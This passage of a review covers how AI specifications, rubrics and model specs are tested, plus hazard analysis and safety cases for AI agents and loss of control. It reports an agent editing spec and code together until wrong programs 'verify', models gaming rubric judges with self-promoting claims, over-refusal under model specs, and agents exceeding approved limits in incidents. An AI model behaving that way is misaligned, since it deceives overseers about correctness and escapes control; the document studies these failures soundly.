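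| Specification not valid code | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a clearly faithful specification. This classification is approximate, since it relied on at most 40 test cases per program and agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered the scores.

Under the same conditions, the three models produced 277 successful proofs for 500 correct programs. Including the 185 for faulty programs, 40% of the 462 successful proofs certified a program that gives wrong answers. The share would be lower in a collection with fewer faulty programs, but the proof alone doesn't show whether a program is correct.

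Specifications that repeated the program's mistake were more common than ones that were merely too weak. One contest problem shows how this can happen. A diamond shape starts as one cell and grows at each step by adding every neighbouring cell, so its size runs 1, 5, 13. The correct program computes $2n(n-1)+1$. When given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. When also given the problem statement, it wrote a definition that followed how the shape grows step by step, and the prover couldn't complete the proof. If a programmer had mistakenly written $4(n-1)+1$, which gives 1, 5, 9, a specification copied from that code would verify just as easily, and DafnyCert would correctly classify it as strong.

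The success rate of proofs is therefore also a bad measure of a model's specifications. On correct programs, the rate was highest, at 22.7%, when the models saw only the code, and 18.5% when they also saw the problem. A developer who selected models or prompts by this number would favor those that copy the code into the specification. In an extreme case from *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an agent wrote the specification and the Dafny code in one step and could revise both until the proof succeeded. It "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the programs known to be wrong.

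Having a second model read the specification helps only partly. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in the Verus-SpecGym experiments, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed on a concrete example. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that reasons about a program in English without writing a formal specification. With GPT-5.5, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs) was 0.91, against 0.26 for the formal method. The comparison is unfair to the formal method, which lost credit whenever its specification was not clearly faithful, even if the prover had correctly rejected a faulty program. Judged only by whether the prover accepted the program, the formal method with GPT-5.5 would have scored about 0.61 across the whole benchmark. That is still far below the English method's score, mainly because GPT-5.5 failed to prove three quarters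 of the correct programs.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had the models work out the requirements before seeing the code, but this raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680 across the three models. Adding rounds of revision, with feedback from the prover and a judge that could accept a failed proof, raised the total to 799. For GPT-5.5, however, the revisions reduced the number from 256 to 251.

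## Testing rubrics, constitutions and other written rules

A solver can't check a rule such as "be objective" as it would a formula, because a person or language model has to interpret the rule first, and another reader may interpret it differently. Developers can still test written rules by collecting cases and looking for ones where the rules lead to a bad verdict or careful readers reach different verdicts. The hard part is knowing which verdicts are bad, because developers can't use the rules they are testing to decide that.

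### Adherence tests

An adherence test avoids this problem by taking the document as given and measuring only whether a model follows it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests models against the 118 statements in behaviour documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each statement, 16 models answered them, and language models judged whether the answers complied. On the main measure, which uses a developer's own model both to answer and to judge, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

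These scores don't show whose rules are better, because a developer whose only rule was to write in full sentences would score close to 100%. The scores also don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out a mix of good and bad answers.

One low score came from an over-strict rule. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm requires the assistant to add a disclaimer, give only generic advice and avoid advice that could injure someone if it were wrong. In one emergency, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for it. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, since CPR is what prevents the harm. A developer who trained a model to raise this score could end up with one that withholds first aid. The score looked like any other failure, and the flaw in the rule only became clear when someone read the judges'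 explanations.

Tests of whether a model follows its written rules are still worth running. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a set of challenging prompts for testing how well models follow the Model Spec. A test of the spec's rule against sycophancy could have caught the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released ten weeks later.

### Requests that set two values against each other

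In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the documents themselves. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude, then had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Many requests also had versions in which the user favoured one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

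Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. A further model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement among a set of models $M$ about a request $x$ is

$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \ \text{SD}_{i \in M}\big(r_i^v\big),$$

where SD is the standard deviation. More than 70,000 scenarios divided most of the models.

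OpenAI trains its models to follow the same document, the Model Spec, so when the models disagree, the document may not determine how they should answer. To test this, three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | At least one model fails | All five fail |
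|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

OpenAI's five models all failed on the same scenario 4.6 times as often when they disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five different answers all break the rules, the rules probably contradict each other or are unclear.

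The percentages are weaker evidence for that than they look, because failures of every kind were more common when the models disagreed. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed about 5% of the time in the random sample and about 6% of the time in the sample where OpenAI's models disagreed. Disagreement predicts violations well, but it is little help in determining whether the document or the models are at fault.

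The individual cases are more convincing, because anyone can read the clauses involved. Some requests were for risky information with possible research uses. Refusing them broke the rule to "assume best intentions", and answering them broke safety rules. In DafnyCert's terms, the Model Spec is infeasible for such requests, since no response is acceptable. It can also be weak. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some models also suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed all the responses.

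The judges often disagreed. Any two reached the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Judging the answer, o3 found no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omissions inaccurate. OpenAI could settle this disagreement by adding a sentence on whether leaving out established facts counts as inaccuracy.

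Looking for disagreement between models can't reveal a fault they all share. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this violates the Model Spec's rule on presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. They found this case only because they also checked compliance in scenarios where the models agreed. The finding doesn't settle whether OpenAI should change the models or the rule, and many people would prefer the refusal.

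Another objection is that results may depend on whether models are forced to choose between values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values in the abstract with what they chose in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also answer that way in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them. The models in Zhang's study wrote free answers and could take a middle position, so the objection applies less there. It also doesn't affect the contradictions, which exist whatever a model prefers. It is a better reason to doubt Zhang's comparisons of which values each company's models favour.

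### Judges from several vendors

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a routine that uses disagreement to revise rules. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco, where content-moderation systems need conversations reliably labeled with categories such as "harassment". Companies usually define such a category in a sentence or two, but Berlin and Swanda write a constitution for each one. The constitution for harassment is over 300 lines long.

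Models from different vendors apply the constitution to real conversations. When they disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a change. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change, and the models then label the same conversations again to check whether the change resolved the disagreement and whether it caused problems elsewhere. The models must come from different vendors because models from one family share biases, so their agreement is poor evidence that the text is clear.

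Berlin and Swanda tested the finished constitutions on conversations they had not used for revision. Each conversation got two labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. The table gives some of the rates of disagreement with Claude Opus 4.6, per 1,000 conversations.

| Model compared with Opus 4.6 | Label | Short definition | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
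| GPT-5.4 | Harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Non-violent crime, intent | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a 57-fold reduction, comes from the first row. Little changed in the last row, where a short definition already worked. The experiment compares a paragraph with a long document, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rounds of revision. Part of the gain may come from narrower categories. The constitutions exclude things like fiction without a real target, and models have fewer chances to disagree about a category that covers less.

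The method's main limit is that model judges can agree on how to apply a wrong rule. If a constitution contained only the sentence "Label every conversation harmless", the judges would all give the same label, and the method would lead to no revisions. Berlin and Swanda also acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases and biases that all the judges share.

Human readers might notice a bad rule, but this approach tends to count their objections as mistakes. Three people reading the constitution for non-violent crime failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. In cases where the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models, the researchers found that people had flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the rules exclude. Those labels are errors under the rules, but they could also be a sign that the exclusion is wrong,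 and someone should consider that before dismissing them.

### Bad answers with perfect scores

A more direct way to test a rubric is to try to write a bad answer that gets full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed Rubric Dropout, automated this in *Rubric Armor*. Their system, RubricArmor, repairs a rubric before training. In one of their examples, the question is what the capital of France is, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that adds that Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

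RubricArmor alternates between attack and repair. In the attack, a language model writes an answer $y$ to the question $x$ that is meant to satisfy the rubric $\mathcal{R}$ despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if a judge gives the answer the full score, $s(x, y; \mathcal{R}) = 1$, and another judge confirms the defect. A repair model then rewrites the rubric as $\mathcal{R}'$. The system keeps it only if the bad answer now loses marks, $s(x, y; \mathcal{R}') < 1$, and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change.

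Yang and colleagues tested the rubric on nine sets of paired answers. One answer in each pair was known to be better, and they counted how often the better answer scored higher under the rubric.

| Way of producing the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model writes it directly from the question | 70.1% |
| RubricArmor, with defects described but no answers written | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, with answers written but no deliberate defects | 72.8% |
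| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped much less than making it produce a bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

Training three small models on RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. Qwen2.5-3B's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, corrected for answer length, was 15.6% before training, 22.8% after training with the best competing rubrics and 24.3% with RubricArmor's. For Qwen3-4B, the win rates were 42.15% with the best competing rubrics and 42.43% with RubricArmor's.

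Yang and colleagues note that the system relies on language models to confirm defects, so a defect that the models don't detect stays in the rubric. RubricArmor's search can also miss defects because it counts an attack only if the answer meets every criterion. The dangerous answer about the baby's fever failed two criteria but still outscored the right one, so the search would not have counted it.

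### Criteria added during training

Some faults in a rubric appear only once a model starts to exploit it. For example, models trained on rubrics have learned to announce that their advice is "the most relevant", which can persuade a judge that it is. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, update the rubric during training. At each step, another language model compares eight pairs of answers to a question, with one answer in each pair from the model in training and the other from an earlier version of it. The comparing model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria, about eight per question after removing duplicates.

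The researchers support this with a bound. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which training would push the model if the rubric were complete, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the direction in which it actually pushes. If the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, then

$$\| g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \| \;\le\; c \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|,$$

where $c$ depends on the model. Each missing criterion that someone adds lowers the limit on the error. The bound doesn't cover adding a criterion that nobody wants.

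Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human-written rubrics, with and without the added criteria. The version below compares answers with those of the original model.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Corrected for length | Science exam (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| The same, with criteria added during training | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |

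The exam results come from separate runs on expert science questions. The human-written rubrics seemed to bring a large gain on AlpacaEval, but it disappeared after the correction for length. The added criteria produced a gain that remained after the correction. Some of these criteria directly penalised padding, including one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

The comparing model's instructions require it to base every new criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. This keeps it from inventing requirements, but it also prevents the method from finding anything that both answers omit. If neither answer tells the parent to have the baby examined today, the comparison won't suggest a criterion for it.

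### Doctors and patients

A doctor could supply that criterion, which is one reason to use physician-written rubrics like HealthBench's. Researchers also use physicians' grades to check automatic judges, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the main judge did nearly as well as another physician would have. Rezaei and colleagues made a similar check with people's grades for 1,000 prompts. The judges they tested distinguished met criteria from unmet ones better on general questions than on expert science questions.

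High agreement of this kind shows that a judge applies the criteria as an expert would, but not that the criteria are the right ones. A physician would agree that the long answer about the baby's fever names two warning signs and recommends frequent feeds, but might still prefer another answer. Testing the rubric requires asking the physician which answer is better overall and comparing that choice with the rubric's scores.

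Such comparisons can also correct the weights. In the fever example, the short answer scores higher only if

$$w_{\text{examine}} + w_{\text{no false claim}} > w_{\text{signs}} + w_{\text{thermometer}} + w_{\text{feeds}}.$$

The original weights give 6 on the left and 7 on the right, so a single comparison by a doctor would rule them out. Each further comparison adds another inequality. If no weights satisfy all the inequalities, a weighted sum can't represent the doctor's judgement. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a version of this on 80 evaluators, with up to eight comparisons from each. It concludes that the resulting weights still need a separate check of how often they lead to the wrong verdict.

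Evidence from patients would be stronger still. The medical experiments by Gunjal, Mahmoud, and Fan and Yoon scored written answers rather than following patients, so they can't show whether a higher rubric score leads to better health. A direct test would randomly assign parents to get advice from one of two models, then record how soon a doctor saw each sick baby and how the baby fared. It would need many families, because serious infections are rare, and no ethics board should approve it if one model was already known to give dangerous advice. Researchers could more easily measure an intermediate step, such as whether parents who read an answer know to call a doctor that day.

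### Asking the public

Many rules for chatbots concern values, and no exam or medical record can settle those. In 2023 Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned 1,127 proposals and 38,252 votes into a constitution. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement $s$ then received the score

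$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

the product of the estimated agreement rates in the groups. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.36. If 65% of each group agree, it scores 0.42, so the method favours rules that both groups accept. The cut-off was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85% agreement in both. The researchers chose it so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. The score doesn't protect a minority too small to form a group of its own.

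Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an account of the same project, reports that the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and one of its principles, on adapting to people with disabilities, had no close match in Anthropic's. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were equally capable, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotype bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability.

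That fits the new principle on disability, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of prompts, and later said this was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. A language model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt proposals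 to allow tailored political content and erotica.

The 80% agreement may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have relied on what it had learned about people's preferences, in which case the agreement would reflect its training instead of the document. OpenAI also never showed participants its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

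Even full agreement would not prove the rules are right. A group of parents could easily prefer the long, reassuring answer about the baby's fever, and users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Participants in the 2025 study judged each answer in isolation, so someone could approve of a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them, each written for its recipient. OpenAI cited such risks as a reason not to simply adopt the majority's view.

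Public input is better suited to questions that depend partly on people's preferences, such as how blunt a chatbot should be. It can also make rules more legitimate, since people may accept a rule they voted against if they think the process was fair. In both projects, though, the company and its partners decided which proposals were feasible, and OpenAI warns that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate to the people consulted.

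## Deriving specifications from hazards and incidents

The tests described so far start with a draft specification and look for faults in it. Safety engineers often start instead by listing unwanted outcomes, then work out how a system could cause them and write rules to prevent that. Nancy Leveson developed one such method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains.

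Older methods mostly look for parts that can break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part met its requirements, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also set off these sensors, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

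### STPA for a refund agent

Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to issue refunds to customers who return goods.

The analysts first list the losses, meaning any outcomes that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Here, a customer could fail to get money they are owed, or the shop could pay money it doesn't owe.

They then identify the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. One hazard (H1) is that the shop still has both the returned goods and the customer's money after the promised date. Another (H2) is that it has refunded more than the returned goods cost. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "The shop must not keep both the goods and the money after the promised date." These constraints are a first draft of the specification, but they don't determine what the agent should do.

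The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. A supervisor sets limits for the agent and reads its reports. The agent sends refund orders to a payment company, which pays the customer's bank and reports the result. The diagram also shows what each controller believes about the thing it controls, because a wrong belief can lead to a harmful order.

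The analysts then look for ways each order could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four such ways.

| How the order can be unsafe | Example for "issue a refund" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | The goods have arrived, but the agent does nothing | H1 |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | The customer kept the goods | H2 |
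| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked the parcel | H2 |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops trying after a failed payment, or keeps trying after a successful one | H1 or H2 |

Finally, the analysts work out causal scenarios, which explain why each of these might happen. Suppose the agent orders a refund and the payment company accepts the order. The next day the bank rejects the payment because the customer has closed the account. The payment company emails the accounts department, where everyone assumes the agent handles refunds. The agent still treats the payment as successful, so it tells the customer the money is coming and closes the case.

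This scenario leads to a rule: after ordering a refund, the agent must keep checking until the bank confirms the payment, and if no confirmation arrives within two days, it must pass the case to a person. For every order $o$, in temporal logic,

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{refund}(o) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 2\text{ days}}\,(\text{confirmed}(o) \lor \text{escalated}(o))\big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $\mathbf{F}_{\le 2\text{ days}}$ means "at some point in the next two days".

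A list of forbidden actions would miss this rule, because the agent harmed the customer by failing to act, and an agent that does nothing complies with every prohibition. A filter like LEANGUARD has the same problem because it checks the calls an agent proposes, and here the agent proposed none. The filter could block the agent from closing the case until the bank confirms. Otherwise the shop needs a separate timer that alerts a person.

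Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, derive a similar duty for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. One loss is that people hear too late that a meeting has moved, so the agent must email every attendee immediately after each change. They put such duties on a "mustlist", alongside lists of actions that the agent may take freely, may never take, or may take only if the user confirms. Another loss is privacy, as when the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. They modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all sequences of actions up to a fixed length, and found leaks only in the model without the rules. The model was small, and they have yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

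Hazard analysis can also extend an existing set of rules, as it did for the medical-records agents discussed earlier. But every rule depends on the losses listed in the first step, so if nobody lists loss of privacy, the later steps won't produce a rule to protect it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, as they do about aircraft crashes. People may well disagree about whether a shop wrongs a customer by refusing a refund one day after the deadline, and STPA leaves that decision to them.

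### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. The available experiments support the claim about scenarios better than the claim about cost.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with two established methods. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts of a system and consider what happens if each one fails. Three groups of seven students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that prevents aircraft collisions, using a different method each time.

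| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but took the longest, at least for beginners. It found only slightly more per minute than FMEA. The shares are percentages of all the requirements the three methods found together, so they leave out any that all the groups missed. The comparison is also based on only nine group sessions.

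*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a larger evaluation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which experts from aviation agencies applied STPA to real systems that had already passed the standard assessments. The experts found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and they learned only afterwards which problems had come up in service. Withholding this information was a good precaution, but the report's conclusions come from surveys of about 20 FAA experts and some colleagues from other agencies, and Thomas also co-wrote the handbook.

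The participants also said that if a company tries a new method and finds hazards that the required methods miss, it has little reason to tell the regulator.

### Hazards in how an AI company works

Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of safeguards for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and found organisational causes of failure as well as technical ones. For example, security staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to shut the agent down while managers want the work finished. Mylius acknowledges that the outline was not meant to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

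Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a fictional AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They reconstructed its safeguards from public documents and applied STPA and two related methods. In one STPA scenario, the staff's order to stop the agent comes too late because the warning sat in a queue or the decision needed several approvals. A specification that requires only that staff be able to stop the agent would miss this, because it sets no time limit.

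With the second method, they looked for missing roles in the published safety frameworks. They found a named role with the power to widen a model's deployment, but none with the power to narrow it. The third method concerns small changes in everyday work. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alert rules that never catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once.

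Tests of a model's abilities would not reveal these problems, because they lie in how the company works. Nobody has shown that they occur at a real company, though, and a role missing from public documents may exist internally. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted hazard analysis and identifies hazards such as a constitution that changes between runs and a report issued with unresolved errors.

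STPA is also limited in scope. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say that their framework doesn't address alignment. It also doesn't fully cover groups of AI agents or systems that modify their own training.

### Harm without malfunction in road vehicles

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs when a driving function works as designed but the design or its specification is inadequate for the situation. For example, an emergency braking system with no faulty parts might mistake a metal sign for a stopped car and brake hard on a motorway. The standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

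ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas. The examples in the lower row are things that engineers might not have thought of.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera |
| Unknown | A horse walks along the road, and the car slows down | A van carries a life-size picture of a cyclist, and the car swerves |

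Engineers can address known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or limiting when the driving function operates, then retesting. To find unknown ones, they need methods that can reveal scenarios they didn't anticipate, such as long drives on public roads, simulations with random combinations of conditions, and data collection from cars already in use. They can then address each hazardous scenario they find in the same way as the known ones.

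Nobody can count the scenarios that remain undiscovered, but testing can limit how often they are likely to occur. If hazardous events happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The maker would need about 300 million kilometres without an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million kilometres. The test routes would have to resemble normal driving, and a major software update would weaken the evidence. The testers must also recognise hazardous events. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o might not have exposed the flattery even if it had run for much longer.

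### Safety cases

A company that has collected evidence like this still has to show that it adds up to a safe system. In aviation, rail and other industries, companies do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A good one also records the reasons for doubting it, which safety engineers call defeaters. For the refund agent, part of a safety case might look like this:

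| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person learns of every failed refund within two days |
| Argument | The agent checks each payment, and a separate timer alerts a person if no confirmation arrives |
| Evidence | In 1,000 simulated rejections, the alert always arrived in time |
| Reason for doubt | A bank might confirm a payment and reverse it a week later |

The doubt in the last row shows a gap in the rule itself, because the agent stops checking once the bank confirms the payment. The shop can change the rule, show that such reversals don't happen, or openly accept the risk.

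Mylius describes how to build a safety case from STPA results. The main claim, that the system is safe, is broken down into claims about each loss, then each hazard, each unsafe control action and each causal scenario, with evidence supporting the lowest-level claims. If an incident later disproves an assumption, the company can trace which claims depended on it.

Safety cases now feature in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in international research plans, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but much of the published work consists of theoretical "sketches". The outline that Mylius analysed is one of these sketches, written in 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. Anthropic has published comparable arguments about its own models, starting with a pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, followed by reports on Claude Opus 4.6 in February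 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mylius cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's prediction that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main warning about safety cases is the loss of the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe. He calls the immediate cause a technical failure and the deeper causes organisational.

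The Nimrod already had a safety case, which could have revealed the danger if it had been prepared carefully. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultancy fees for one stage of the work exceeded £3 million.

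The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. By the formula above, 30 years without a particular kind of accident rule out only rates higher than about one every ten years, with 95% confidence. This limit assumes a constant risk, but the risk of a fuel leak can rise as an aircraft ages.

A regulator who checks only that a safety case exists and has all its parts is using a compliance checklist, with the weaknesses already described. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence to support using safety cases for regulatory oversight. Recording doubts should help if someone has the time and authority to look for them. In the Nimrod case, people already believed the aircraft was safe, so they had little reason to look.

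### Corrections after an incident

After an incident, specification writers can work from a real bad outcome instead of imagining one. Investigators can check whether the specification allowed that outcome and, if so, add a rule. Mylius describes CAST, a method for investigating accidents that uses the same diagrams as STPA. Researchers have applied it to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, among others.

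The new rule can easily be too narrow. If one customer complains about a refund sent to a closed account, the shop could add a rule about closed accounts and still miss payments that fail for other reasons. Engineers may also fail to apply the lesson to other specifications. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012, 19 years after the Warsaw accident. The touchdown was so soft that the switches on the landing gear didn't register the aircraft's weight, and the thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

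Incidents with AI agents are harder to learn from because reports describe them in different ways. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's surroundings allowed an action outside its approved limits to take effect. This suggests that developers need rules for permissions and networks as well as for the agent. However, the figure may be high partly because failed attempts are less likely to be reported. None of the evaluations reported everything needed to estimate how often agents stop safely and how often they exceed their limits.

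Learning from incidents works well for refunds, because failures are fairly common, customers complain, and the shop can still pay them. It works badly for harms that are rare or irreversible. A disaster with a 1% chance each year takes a century on average to produce its first report. If the harm is irreversible, the report comes too late for the people affected, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to correct the specification. Carlucci and colleagues note that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control over AI, so analysts have no past cases from which to estimate its probability.

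Companies can get earlier warnings by recording hazards as well as losses. A rejected refund that nobody noticed for three days is worth investigating even if the customer eventually got the money. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that AI companies track how long staff take to act on an alert, how many exceptions to permissions have built up, and how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check. These figures can show that a safeguard is weakening before anyone is hurt.
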